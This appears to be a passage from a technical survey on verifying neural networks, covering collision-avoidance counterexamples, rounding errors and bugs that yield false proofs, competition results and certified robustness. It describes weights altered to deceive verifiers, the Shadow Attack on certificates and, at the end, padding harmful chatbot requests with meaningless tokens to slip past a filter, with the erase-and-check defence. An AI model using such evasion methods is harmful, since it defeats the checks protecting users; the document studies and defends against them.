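A safety proof that assumes noise-free sensors, a prompt pilot and an intruder that holds its course may not apply to real flights, which may not meet those assumptions. If the aircraft collide even under these assumptions, the counterexample is stronger for it, because sensor noise, a slow pilot or a swerving intruder can't have caused the collision.

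Bak and Tran worked backwards from collisions. They divided all the near-collision states into about 1.27 million pieces and, for each piece and each possible advisory, calculated exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier. They then ran the networks on those earlier states and discarded any where the networks would not have given that advisory. They repeated this step until either no states remained, which ruled out that collision, or they reached a starting point more than 60,760 feet away, outside the system's range. In the second case, the networks had steered the drone from a legitimate start into a collision.

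Bak and Tran first rounded the inputs to a grid to keep the number of network runs finite. The rounding itself might cause a collision in the rounded system, so they replayed each one on the original networks. If the original avoided the collision, they made the grid finer and tried again. They proved that this process eventually either shows that the rounded system is safe or finds a collision in the original.

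It found collisions in the original, usually in less than a minute. In one, both aircraft are at the same altitude. The drone flies at 114 feet per second (about 78 miles per hour), and the intruder approaches from behind at 1,100 feet per second, starting 61,462 feet away. The drone has already cleared the intruder's path, and the starting figures imply that the two would pass more than 4,000 feet apart if both kept flying straight. Seven seconds later, the system orders a right turn. It keeps the drone turning right for almost all of the next 54 seconds, through nearly 90 degrees, until the aircraft are 254 feet apart.

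An intruder flying at roughly the speed of sound is unusual, but the designers trained the networks for a range that includes that speed. In another case, the intruder flew at 390 feet per second, or about 266 miles per hour. A few seconds before the collision, the system switched from a weak left turn to a strong right turn, just as the intruder's bearing passed from −180 to 180 degrees. Both bearings are directly behind the drone, but they are far apart as inputs to a network. Bak and Tran consider this jump the likely cause.

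Some cases are less clear-cut. In one collision, with the drone flying at 964 feet per second, the final distance was 498.5 feet, 1.5 feet inside the limit. In another, the system ordered a turn as soon as the intruder came into range, but the drone was too slow to escape. A longer alerting range might have prevented that collision. Bak and Tran tested the networks but not the table, so some of the faults may come from the table's design rather than its compression.

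The collisions are also rare. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million random encounters under the same assumptions. Batches with both aircraft at the same altitude averaged 17 near-collisions, and batches with changing vertical separation averaged 0.07. The networks could therefore reduce collisions overall while causing a few that would not otherwise have happened. Designers usually judge such systems by comparing the average risk with and without them, which can hide cases like the right turn above.

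Bak and Tran proved safety only for a drone flying at between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof checked 3.7 million cases in about 32 minutes. The full speed range begins at 100 feet per second, and 1,000 is faster than airliners normally cruise, so the guarantee covers little of what most drones do. It also applies only to the version with rounded inputs. A manufacturer could install that version, probably with a small loss of performance, but Bak and Tran point out that it would behave like a large lookup table, which is what the networks were meant to replace.

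### Counterexamples in the tables

Lookup tables can also be unsafe. In *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015) examined a development version of the tables for ACAS Xa, the system for crewed aircraft. The FAA sponsored the work, and the team reported its findings to the system's designers.

The team used hybrid-systems verification, which models continuous motion together with discrete decisions such as a new advisory. For each advisory, they worked out a safe region, the set of intruder positions from which no near-collision can occur if the pilot complies. Suppose the advisory is to climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more. The slowest permitted response traces a curve and then a straight climbing line. A complying aircraft will be on or above this path, so an intruder that stays more than 100 feet below the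 path is safe. The team proved the regions correct with a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof. Comparing a table entry with its region then takes only simple arithmetic.

The team checked the table's advice at all 648,591,384,375 grid points. Assuming the pilot responds after three seconds, either the table's advice was provably safe or no advisory was at 97.7% of the points. The other 2.3%, about 15 billion points, were counterexamples, where the table's advice was not provably safe but another advisory was.

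In one encounter, the aircraft is climbing at 3,000 feet per minute, and an intruder 1,200 feet above is descending at the same rate. Without any advice, the two would cross in altitude well before they met. The table's advice is "do not climb", which levels the aircraft off and leads to a near-collision about 20 seconds later. The main cause was an inaccurate estimate of horizontal timing, so the designers began to improve that part of the system.

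Many of the 15 billion points posed no real danger. The 2015 analysis assumed that a pilot would follow one advisory forever, whereas ACAS X can issue a new one every second. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues allowed for later corrections in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* (2016), which reduced the number of counterexamples to between 32 million and 899 million, depending on the assumed pilot response. Some of these may also be false alarms, because the safe regions are conservative and the most extreme pilot behaviour may be unrealistic. The remaining counterexamples are best treated as situations for engineers to investigate.

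The proofs have limits similar to those in the drone studies. They assume that the intruder flies straight and the sensors are perfect, and the comparison covers only grid points, although the real system interpolates between them. Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer (2021), in *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X*, criticise earlier analyses for restricting the intruder's manoeuvres so severely. Jeannin and colleagues suggested checking each advisory in flight and replacing it if it fell outside the safe region, which would be a safety filter like those in a later section.

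### What the standards bodies adopted

In December 2020, the American standards body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE published matching standards for ACAS Xu. In EUROCAE's *Minimum Operational Performance Standards for Airborne Collision Avoidance System Xu (ACAS Xu)* (2020), the scope statement for the algorithms refers to "the process of optimizing the lookup tables" and does not mention neural networks, so the adopted design appears to use tables. That design gives both vertical and horizontal advice, unlike the prototype that the networks imitated.

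The scope statement gives no reason for the choice. The collisions that Bak and Tran found cannot be the reason, because they published more than a year later. One guess is that the tables were the established design and nobody had an accepted way to certify the networks.

Verification researchers have used these networks for years to compare tools. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight* (Genin, Papusha and colleagues) describes the networks and their properties as "now a benchmark". This use has probably helped the tools to improve, but it has also directed much of the effort towards open-loop properties of a prototype, and proving those properties faster does not make any aircraft safer.

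### Aviation's rules for machine learning

Conventional certification requires developers to trace software back to written requirements. This is difficult for a neural network because its individual weights don't correspond to written requirements. EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, instead asks in its 2024 guidance for "learning assurance", which is evidence about the training data, the training process, and the model's performance on new inputs within a defined operating range. The guidance covers models that stay fixed after training. Formal proofs can be part of this evidence, but they do not replace the rest.

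The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance likewise separates systems that have finished learning from those that keep learning in service, like the adaptive controllers in the previous section. A joint committee of the standards bodies EUROCAE and SAE has been drafting a common process for developing and approving aircraft systems that contain machine learning. In late 2025, EASA opened a consultation on more formal rules. These rules are changing quickly, and what a regulator accepts for a particular aircraft may differ from the published documents.

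## Neural network verifiers and the arithmetic of real computers

Rounding by either the verifier or the neural network can undermine a proof. The verifier may round its own calculations, as Reluplex did, but there are good remedies for this, such as exact fractions or intervals that always round outwards. The network also rounds when it runs, and most verifiers don't account for this because they model the network as computing with exact real numbers.

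### Sums that depend on their order

Single precision, the usual number format for neural networks, keeps 24 significant binary digits. It can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ (16,777,216), but just above that it can represent only the even ones. Adding 1 to 2²⁴ therefore gives 2²⁴ after rounding, and computing 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ from left to right gives 0. Double precision keeps 53 digits and gives the correct answer, 1. Single precision also gives 1 if the computer subtracts first and then adds the 1.

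A neural network's computation consists largely of long sums, and programmers seldom choose the order of addition. The order depends on the processor, the software library and the number of images processed at once. On parallel hardware, it can change from one run to the next.

Rounding errors are usually tiny, but they can make a property that holds in exact arithmetic fail on a computer. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), which some networks use because it is quick to compute. In exact arithmetic, a larger input always gives a larger output. In single precision, an input of 15 gives 0.9375, but an input of about 15.000003 gives about 0.93749994.

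### Counterexamples to "proved" answers

Researchers mostly test verifiers on robustness, the property that a network gives the same answer for every image within a stated distance of a given one. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, examined MIPVerify, a verifier designed to prove or disprove robustness in every case. They trained small networks on the standard data sets MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs). They ran each network with five versions of its main operation from the popular PyTorch library, two for ordinary processors and three for graphics processors (GPUs).

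From each data set, the researchers took 32 images that MIPVerify had proved robust and darkened each one until the proof only just succeeded. They tested each image with five versions of the arithmetic, for a total of 320 cases. They found an image that refuted the proof in 82 cases, 16 of the 160 for the digits and 66 of the 160 for the photographs. The fastest version, which also rounds most heavily, accounted for 32 of the 82.

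The darkened images were borderline by design, so this error rate does not apply to ordinary images. CROWN, a more cautious verifier that sometimes returns "unknown", proved 29 of the 32 original digits robust but none of the darkened ones. Its caution left a margin for rounding error. But when Jia and Rinard chose the network's weights themselves, they could make CROWN give a wrong answer too, for all five versions of the arithmetic.

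Jia and Rinard reject the use of a small safety margin to solve the problem, such as proving robustness at a distance of 0.1 and promising it only at 0.09999. Their reason is that nobody has shown that the margin is large enough, and the error may be much larger in some networks.

### Theoretical and practical soundness

In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity distinguish two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if whatever it proves is true of the network in exact arithmetic, and practically sound if whatever it proves is true of the network as it runs, for every order in which the hardware might add numbers.

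A four-term sum shows how a verifier can correctly bound the exact result of a calculation and still miss the result a computer produces. Many verifiers use interval arithmetic, which tracks a lower and an upper limit for each result and rounds them outwards. If a verifier computes 1 + 1 + 2²⁴ − 2²⁴ from left to right in single precision, every step is exact, and the interval contains only the true answer, 2. But a computer that starts from 2²⁴ and adds each 1 separately loses both to rounding, and gets 0 after subtracting 2²⁴. An interval calculation in that second order would have given the range from 0 to 4, which covers both answers.

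Szász and colleagues proved that this can happen on any hardware that may add numbers in any order, and that the more elaborate methods in leading verifiers have the same weakness. If the hardware always uses one known order, interval arithmetic in that order is practically sound. Otherwise, the verifier needs an order that produces the most extreme result. Simple rules, such as adding the largest numbers first, do not always find such an order, and the team suspects that finding one is NP-hard in general.

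The researchers then tested eight verifiers in ten configurations on digit classifiers they had altered to misbehave only under certain arithmetic. One altered network classified 98.11% of test images correctly in double precision and 0.11% in single precision.

| What triggers the misbehaviour | Verifiers that missed it |
|---|---|
| A precision different from the verifier's own | All |
| Order of addition, easy version | None |
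| Order of addition, harder version | MIPVerify, MN-BaB, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN |
| Order of addition, hardest version | All |

According to Szász and colleagues, the four verifiers that caught the harder version (DeepPoly, RefinePoly, DeepZ and RefineZono) probably did so by luck, since their methods don't guarantee it. The hardest network behaved normally in all eight computing environments the team tried, so in that case the verifiers missed a possible fault rather than an observed one. The easy network did misbehave. On a GPU running PyTorch, it got 0.11% of images right when it processed them one at a time and 98.11% when it processed them in batches of ten.

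### Ordinary weights and altered weights

Both teams deliberately looked for cases where rounding invalidates a proof, so their results do not show how often this happens with ordinary networks. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) has the best evidence on that.

Murray studied a certifier, a fast kind of verifier that checks one image at a time. It uses the margin by which the network's top score beats each other score, and a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much the margin can change per unit of change in the image. The certifier approves the image if the margin exceeds L times the stated distance. If the margin is 3, L is 8 and the distance is 0.3, the margin can fall by at most 2.4. That leaves 0.6, so only rounding errors larger than 0.6 could change the network's answer. This certifier computes in exact fractions and has been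 formally verified, so any false certificate must come from rounding in the network.

On three ordinary image classifiers, Murray found no image that refuted a certificate at the usual distances of 0.141 to 0.3. Refutations appeared only at distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are too small to matter in practice. Murray then altered the weights to magnify the rounding. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, but 24 of its 9,549 certificates were demonstrably false at the usual distance. The other two classifiers had 204 (2.5%) and 370 (7.9%) false certificates. The certifier could not detect the change because the altered networks are almost the same as the originals in exact arithmetic.

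Murray's remedy is to calculate how far rounding could shift the scores anywhere within the stated distance, and to require that much extra margin. The resulting certifier rejected every certificate that the searches had shown to be false. The table shows the share of test images that each method can certify for the ordinary networks.

| Data set | Exact arithmetic assumed | Allowing for rounding | Same, with a double-precision run to tighten the limits |
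|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 95.74% | 95.50% | 95.65% |
| Fashion MNIST (clothing) | 83.65% | 82.16% | 82.98% |
| CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 46.12% | 18.90% | 32.95% |

At least 98% of the original certificates for the first two data sets therefore also hold for the rounded network, provided the hardware follows the standard rounding rules. This is stronger evidence than a failed search for counterexamples. For CIFAR-10, many certificates remain in doubt, although most may well be true. Murray checked the theory with a theorem prover, but the certifier itself is unverified.

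### Bugs in the verifiers

A verifier is a large program, and an ordinary coding mistake can make it produce a false proof whatever arithmetic it uses. Such mistakes are hard to notice. Anyone can check a reported counterexample by running the network on it, but to show that a reported proof is false, a sceptic has to find a counterexample, and for hard test problems nobody may know whether one exists.

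Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) built test problems with known answers for *SoundnessBench*. They trained 26 small networks to give wrong answers at chosen points and to make those points hard to find with the usual searches for counterexamples. Strong searches failed to find 206 of these planted counterexamples. Any verifier that reports a proof for one of these problems is wrong, because a counterexample is already known.

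Three of four well-known tools returned false proofs when tested: α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT and the 2023 version of Marabou. On one network with nine planted counterexamples, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each returned nine false proofs in one of their two modes. Both used the same software library, which wrongly assumed that when a layer averages small patches of an image, the patches never overlap or have gaps between them. The library's developers have since fixed the error. The 2023 version of Marabou returned false proofs for 19 of 20 problems about vision transformers, a more complicated type of image network, and its developers could only guess at the cause.

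Cross-checking two verifiers can miss errors in code they share. Here, the verifiers agreed because both used the same faulty library, so their agreement was not independent evidence that the result was correct.

### The 2026 competition

VNN-COMP, the annual contest whose scoring we described earlier, has grown quickly. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) ranked seven tools, and Ladner and colleagues ranked 13 a year later. α,β-CROWN won both times. The developers of Vibecheck, the 2026 runner-up, built it in two months with an AI coding assistant.

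The networks ranged from about a hundred parameters (adjustable numbers) to 138 million. The verifier α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of the largest network, an image classifier, though some of these properties allowed changes to only a single pixel. The vision transformers had at most 76,000 parameters but were much harder to verify, so parameter count alone is a poor predictor of whether verifiers can handle a network.

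The main track had 3,373 problems. The last column combines wrong answers with missing counterexamples.

| Tool | Solved | Incorrect, or counterexample missing |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,637 | 94 |
| Bright | 2,048 | 0 |
| NNV | 1,991 | 0 |
| CORA | 1,776 | 1 |
| n2v | 1,677 | 0 |
| ACT | 1,558 | 10 |
| SuperSimple | 1,551 | 14 |
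| nnenum | 1,378 | 58 |
| SobolBox | 559 | 2 |
| Agate | 254 | 955 |

Agate is an early prototype, and its developer attributes the 955 to a last-minute bug that garbled the counterexamples the tool printed. The column is therefore a poor measure of false proofs.

The scoring rule also allows some unsoundness. SobolBox, the sampling tool from the first section, earned credit for 204 "proved" answers. A wrong answer loses 15 times as many points as a correct one earns, so a tool gains on average by answering whenever its chance of being right is above 15/16, or about 94%. That threshold may be reasonable in a contest, but an aircraft regulator would presumably require a higher one.

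A bigger difficulty is that the organisers can penalise a false proof only if they know of a counterexample. ACT received credit for proofs on all 200 vision-transformer problems, and the next best tool received credit for 123. ACT may be that good, but the benchmark's creators had removed most problems with known counterexamples, and they warn that it may not expose unsound tools. Marabou also had a perfect score on this benchmark in 2023, and its proofs later turned out to be unsound.

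The organisers also changed how they check counterexamples. Earlier contests allowed for rounding by accepting counterexamples that broke the specification's limits slightly. This could make two contradictory answers correct, because one tool could prove the original property while another refuted the loosened version. In 2026 a counterexample's input had to meet the specification exactly, and the organisers ran it through one fixed version of a standard program. If the output also violated the property exactly, the counterexample counted against any tool that had reported a proof. If the output came within 0.0001 of a violation, the tool that found it kept its points, but no other tool lost any. This makes the results reproducible, but they depend on how one program rounds, and Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases could come out differently elsewhere.

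### Proofs that others can check, real code and whole numbers

Some researchers have built verifiers that output a proof along with the answer, so that a separate, much simpler program can check each step. The checker then replaces the verifier in the trusted base, meaning everything that has to be correct for the proof to count. This could catch mistakes like the one in the shared library, and it would matter less whether a person or an AI wrote the verifier. Ladner and colleagues name such proofs as a long-term goal for the contest. Zhou and colleagues point out that, so far, each proof-producing method works only with a particular verifier. A checked proof may also assume exact arithmetic, in which case the rounding gap remains.

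Verifying the code that runs would close that gap more directly. Manino and colleagues tried eight general-purpose software verifiers on 912 C programs, from single functions to whole networks of up to 170,000 parameters. On average the tools gave the right answer for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%, and they could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. For now, methods like Murray's, which bound the rounding error without following every instruction, look more practical.

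Engineers can also avoid the problem by building networks that compute with whole numbers, which a computer adds exactly in any order as long as the total isn't too large to store. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting weights and signals to multiples of fixed steps, coarse enough that rounding removes any error. This makes a verifier's answer trustworthy, but the verifier may still find that the network isn't robust. The 2026 contest included three traffic-sign classifiers in which nearly every weight is +1 or −1. The best tool found counterexamples for 36 of 45 robustness properties, and no tool proved any of the rest.

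### How much rounding matters without an attacker

Murray's results suggest that rounding is probably a minor worry for a developer who trains a network honestly and runs it in single precision. Bugs in the verifier seem a more likely source of false proofs.

Gaps in the specification are a larger problem than either. The collision-avoidance networks in the previous section satisfied many of their formal properties and still steered drones into near-collisions that perfect arithmetic would not have prevented.

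The ranking changes when the network comes from an outside supplier. A company might accept the network because a verifier has proved it robust, but the altered networks show that such a proof can be worthless if the supplier is dishonest, so verifiers that ignore rounding are unsuitable for checking suppliers' networks.

Smaller number formats may also give honest developers more to worry about. Manino and colleagues note that specialised chips tend to use 16-bit or even 8-bit formats. When Murray ran the ordinary classifiers in a 16-bit format, refutations appeared at distances of up to 0.009, thousands of times larger than in single precision. In that format, the certifier that allows for rounding could not certify a single image.

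## Certified robustness of image classifiers

Many of the proofs in the previous section concerned robustness. A classifier has certified robustness if there is a proof that small changes to an image cannot alter its answer. Researchers wanted these proofs largely because defences that had been tested but not proven kept failing.

### Adversarial examples and broken defences

An adversarial example is usually defined narrowly in this research as an image that looks ordinary but that the network labels incorrectly. An attacker with a copy of the network can make one by calculating how each pixel affects the error and adjusting the pixels, in many small steps, to increase it. Training uses the same kind of calculation to adjust the network's weights and reduce the error.

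Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, tested nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year and that were supposed to withstand an attacker with full access to the network. Seven relied on making the gradient useless to the attacker, who uses it to choose which pixels to change. Some passed the image through a step that has no gradient, and others transformed it at random. This stopped the standard attacks, but the adversarial examples still existed. Athalye and colleagues replaced the step that had no gradient with a smooth approximation, or averaged the gradient over many random transformations. They broke six of the defences completely and one partly. Four of the seven, when used on their own, left the classifier with an accuracy of 0% under attack.

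Adversarial training did much better. This method generates adversarial examples during training and teaches the network to label them correctly. One such network correctly labelled 47% of attacked images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. But a network that withstands one attack may still fail against a better one. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, counted 18 published defences that later attacks had shown to be weaker than reported. A defender therefore has to show that no attack works, which is what a certificate attempts to do.

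### The threat model

A threat model describes what an attacker wants, knows and can do. A certificate applies to any change to the image up to a given size, regardless of what the attacker knows or how clever they are.

A program stores a colour image as a list of numbers, three per pixel, which researchers usually scale to between 0 and 1. If the attacker adds δ₁ to the first number, δ₂ to the second and so on, a norm of the list δ measures the size of the change. The ℓ2 norm is √(δ₁² + δ₂² + …), the ordinary distance between two points. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single number. Both are ℓp norms. An ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 lets the attacker change every number in the image by up to 8 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

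### Randomized smoothing

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, certify a vote instead of a single run of the network. Their program makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, asks the network to label every copy and answers with the most common label. The noise is Gaussian (it follows a bell curve) with standard deviation σ, and is independent for each number in the image. If the winning label has a share pA of the votes and the runner-up has pB, no change with an ℓ2 norm below *r* can alter the winner, where

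r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a normally distributed variable is below the point z standard deviations above its mean, and Φ⁻¹ converts that probability back to z. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33.

For simplicity, suppose there are only two labels, A and B, and the network labels 99% of the noisy copies A. An attacker who shifts the image by δ also shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies, and the proof bounds how many votes A can lose as a result. It uses no fact about the network except the 99%, so it must hold for the worst network consistent with that figure. That network answers B for everything beyond a flat boundary at right angles to δ, because placing its 1% of B answers there lets the shift increase them the most.

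Along δ, the noise follows a one-dimensional bell curve with 99% of it on A's side of the boundary, so the boundary lies 2.33σ from the original image. After a shift by δ, A's share is Φ(2.33 − ‖δ‖/σ), which is above one half whenever ‖δ‖ is less than 2.33σ. Every other network that gives A 99% at the original image gives it at least this share after the shift. When pB = 1 − pA, the general formula gives the same radius, 2.33σ.

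With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33) ≈ 1.16. A shift of length 1 would still leave A with at least 63% of the votes. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no formula can guarantee a larger radius without more information about the network, because for any larger shift, some network with the same vote shares changes its answer.

A radius of 1.16 allows only small changes to an image. A standard photograph from ImageNet, a large collection with 1,000 labels, has 224 × 224 pixels with three colour values each, or 150,528 numbers. An attacker could use most of the allowance to change one number from 0 to 1. Spread evenly, the allowance is 1.16/√150,528 ≈ 0.003 per number, or about three quarters of a grey level. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover an attacker who can change every number by one full grey level. The noise is much larger, with a standard deviation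 of about 127 grey levels.

Because the theorem applies to any network, smoothing was the only certified defence in 2019 shown to be feasible on full-resolution ImageNet. The table gives the results. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the classifier labels correctly with a certificate of at least the stated radius. Standard accuracy is the share it labels correctly when there is no attack.

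| ℓ2 radius | Certified accuracy | Standard accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Standard accuracy decreases down the table because larger radii require more noise, which hides both the attack and the image's content.

Nobody can calculate the vote shares exactly, so the program estimates them. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image, which took 110 seconds, and accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate was false. Even a unanimous vote of 100,000 copies certifies a radius of only about 4σ. A program in service would probably use far fewer copies. With 100 copies an answer took 0.15 seconds, but in one setting the program declined to answer for 12% of images because the vote was too close. An attacker can make the program abstain in this way, because a change slightly smaller than the certified radius can bring the vote near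 a tie. This does not violate the certificate, which concerns the outcome of a vote with unlimited copies, but a machine that has to act on the label may not get one.

### Bound propagation and certified training

Bound propagation is deterministic. Its simplest version applies the interval arithmetic from the previous section to the network, layer by layer. If the correct label's lowest possible score is above every other label's highest possible score, the image has a certificate.

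Interval arithmetic usually gives ranges that are too wide because it ignores how neurons depend on each other. If two neurons always have the same value, somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, their difference is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range from −0.2 to 0.2. These errors build up from layer to layer, and in ordinary networks the final ranges are too wide to prove anything.

Certified training deals with this by penalising the network for the worst scores within the calculated ranges, so it learns weights that keep the ranges narrow. Calculating the ranges more precisely during training produces worse networks. One explanation, given in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026), is that precise bounds jump as the weights change, which makes training harder. The best recent methods combine the interval penalty with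 adversarial training. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, and Melis and colleagues also train the certified network to imitate an adversarially trained teacher network.

The next table compares networks on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ perturbation limit of 8/255. The attack figures come from AutoAttack, a standard collection of strong attacks.

| Network | Standard accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Certified accuracy |
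|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained teacher | 73.55% | 41.99% | About 0% |
| Plain interval training | 48.51% | Not given | 35.28% |
| De Palma | 55.13% | Not given | 35.52% |
| Melis and colleagues | 53.69% | 36.69% | 35.84% |
| Competition network, Ladner and colleagues | 57.19% | Not given | 35.49% |
| SortNet | 54.84% | Not given | 40.39% |

For comparison, Athalye and colleagues trained an undefended network to 95% accuracy on the same photographs. Certification at this limit therefore lowers standard accuracy by around 40 percentage points, and about two thirds of the images still have no certificate. The loss is smaller when networks are certified against smaller changes. At 2/255, a network from the 2026 competition has 83.54% standard accuracy and 66.04% certified accuracy. Handwritten digits are easier still to certify. Melis and colleagues certify 93.98% of them at a limit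 of 0.3, or about 77 grey levels.

The "about 0%" for the teacher means that a verifier failed to prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each, not that the teacher is easy to fool. SortNet, whose unusual architecture prevents the output from changing faster than the input, does particularly well at this limit. Certified accuracy has improved slowly for more conventional networks. In this table, the newer methods improve on plain interval training, which dates from 2018, by less than one percentage point in certified accuracy, although they raise standard accuracy by between 5 and 9 points.

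### Attackers who ignore the limit

All these figures apply to an attacker who starts with someone else's image and makes a small change to it. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to work this way and keep their changes invisible, and found no compelling example. Spammers compose their images from scratch. People who stream a boxing match illegally can crop the picture or film a television screen to evade automatic detection, since their viewers will put up with a worse picture. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can show its camera anything.

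The usual example in the research is a stop sign subtly altered so that a driverless car misreads it. Gilmer and colleagues point out that knocking the sign over is easier, needs no knowledge of machine learning and works every time. The car has to cope with missing signs anyway, because the wind also blows them over.

Norms are also a poor measure of how visible a change is. If a 224 × 224 image is black on the left and white on the right, moving the edge by one pixel changes 672 numbers by the full range, which is an ℓ2 distance of √672 ≈ 26. That is more than 20 times the radius of 1.16 in the smoothing example, yet few people would notice the difference.

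### Certificates for wrong answers

A certificate guarantees that the label stays the same for nearby images, but not that the label is right. Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein (2020) exploit this in *Breaking certified defenses*. Their "Shadow Attack" makes large but smooth changes to an image, mostly lightening or darkening parts of it, so that the result still looks natural. It searches for a change that gives nearly all noisy copies of the image the same wrong label, which leads the smoothed classifier to certify that label. In one case, the classifier certified an altered image of a black swan as a hook.

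On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, attacked images received an average certified radius of 0.65, compared with 0.47 for untouched images, so the wrong labels appeared more robust than the correct ones. On ImageNet with the same noise, attacked images had the smaller average radius, 0.38 compared with 0.61, so an unusually small radius might hint at an attack. The attack also worked against networks certified by bound propagation. At a limit of 8/255, about 33% of attacked images received a wrong label with a certificate, while about 28% of untouched images received a certified correct label. Ghiasi and colleagues stress that the certificates were "technically correct", since the attack had moved the images much further than the certified distance.

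Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, conclude more broadly that a certificate gives no information about whether someone has tampered with an image. They describe a classifier that ignores the image and always votes for the same label with a share of 0.75. With σ = 0.5, the smoothing formula would certify every image at a radius of 0.34, even though the classifier is useless.

Certificates may help an attacker who can see them. No change to the image within the certified radius alters the label, so the attacker can skip that region and search further away. In *Et Tu Certifications* (2023), Cullen and colleagues report that an attack using this information found the smallest adversarial change 74% more often than comparable attacks. They therefore recommend showing certificates only to trusted users.

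Much of the critics' complaint is about how researchers present the method. For instance, *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) states that the smoothing guarantee allows the use of smoothed models "in safety-critical systems with confidence in their reliability". The theorem justifies confidence only that small changes to an image will not alter the model's answer. Reliability also depends on whether that answer was correct and on what else might happen to the image.

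### What a certificate is worth inside its limits

Within its threat model, certification ends the arms race between attacks and defenses, apart from the rounding errors covered in the previous section. No future attack of the kind covered can take a certified network below its certified accuracy, whereas an adversarially trained network's robustness is known only for the attacks people have tried. The Shadow Attack supports this point, because it succeeded by leaving the certified region and refuted no certificates.

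Whether the security justifies the loss of accuracy is less clear. In the table above, the teacher does better than the certified network of Melis and colleagues both on untouched images (73.55% against 53.69%) and under the strongest attacks tried (41.99% against 36.69%). The certified network is the better choice only if someone finds a much stronger attack on the teacher. Even if such an attack reduced the teacher's accuracy on attacked images to zero, the certified network would get more images right overall only if attackers supplied more than about 36% of them. A complete collapse seems unlikely, given that adversarial training held up well against attacks in 2018 when other defences failed.

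This calculation weights all mistakes equally. If a single successful attack would be a disaster, a system's operator might accept many more errors on ordinary images. But an attacker with so much to gain would also have good reason to make larger changes to an image than the certificate covers.

Cullen and colleagues accept that even partial protection makes a model more secure, but they expect the word "guarantee" to make users complacent, and warn of "security theater". This worry is plausible, though they offer no evidence that users have relaxed other precautions.

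### Patches, camera movements and text

Researchers have responded by certifying other kinds of change. For stickers and other patches, the certificate can come from counting votes. Suppose a classifier labels 100 small crops of an image separately and picks the label with the most votes. If a sticker of a given size can overlap at most 20 crops, it can change at most 20 votes. Moving all 20 from the winning label to the runner-up would shrink the lead by 40, so a lead of more than 40 votes is safe whatever the sticker looks like. Adding a sticker is closer to what an attacker might do to a road sign, but the guarantee covers only stickers up to the assumed size.

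Rotations and other movements are harder to certify because a small movement changes many pixels at once. MetaRoom, a benchmark in the 2026 competition, covers a camera moving through a room. A detailed three-dimensional scan gives the lowest and highest value each pixel can take during the movement, and the verifier checks that the label stays the same throughout those ranges. Ladner and colleagues report that the movements are about a hundredth of a millimetre, or 0.00025 degrees for rotations. A working robot's camera would shake by more than that.

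Text has no grey levels, so certificates for it need another measure of distance. One option is to count the insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one sequence into another. The competition's text benchmark, safeNLP, instead uses a language model to convert each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, which a network with about 4,000 parameters sorts into two classes. One version recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a robot, and the other concerns medical questions. The benchmark's creators generated misspelt and reworded versions of each sentence, converted them to lists, and drew the smallest box that contained all the lists. A proof then covers every point in the box.

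The proof has two gaps. The box contains only the versions that its creators thought to generate, so a new rewording may fall outside it. The proof also starts from the language model's output, so it assumes, without checking, that the model works correctly, even though the model is the largest and least understood component.

### Language models

The threat model is harder to state for chatbots. The attacker writes the whole prompt, so there is no original for it to stay close to, and the output is free text that someone has to judge as harmful or not. Guarantees are available for narrower attacks, such as adding meaningless characters to the end of a harmful request to get it past a filter. In a method called erase-and-check, the filter checks the full prompt, then the prompt without its last token (a word or piece of a word), then without its last two, and so on up to a fixed limit. It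 blocks the prompt if it classifies any version as harmful. If the padding is within the limit, one of those versions is the original request, so the filter will always block the padded prompt if it would have blocked the request alone.

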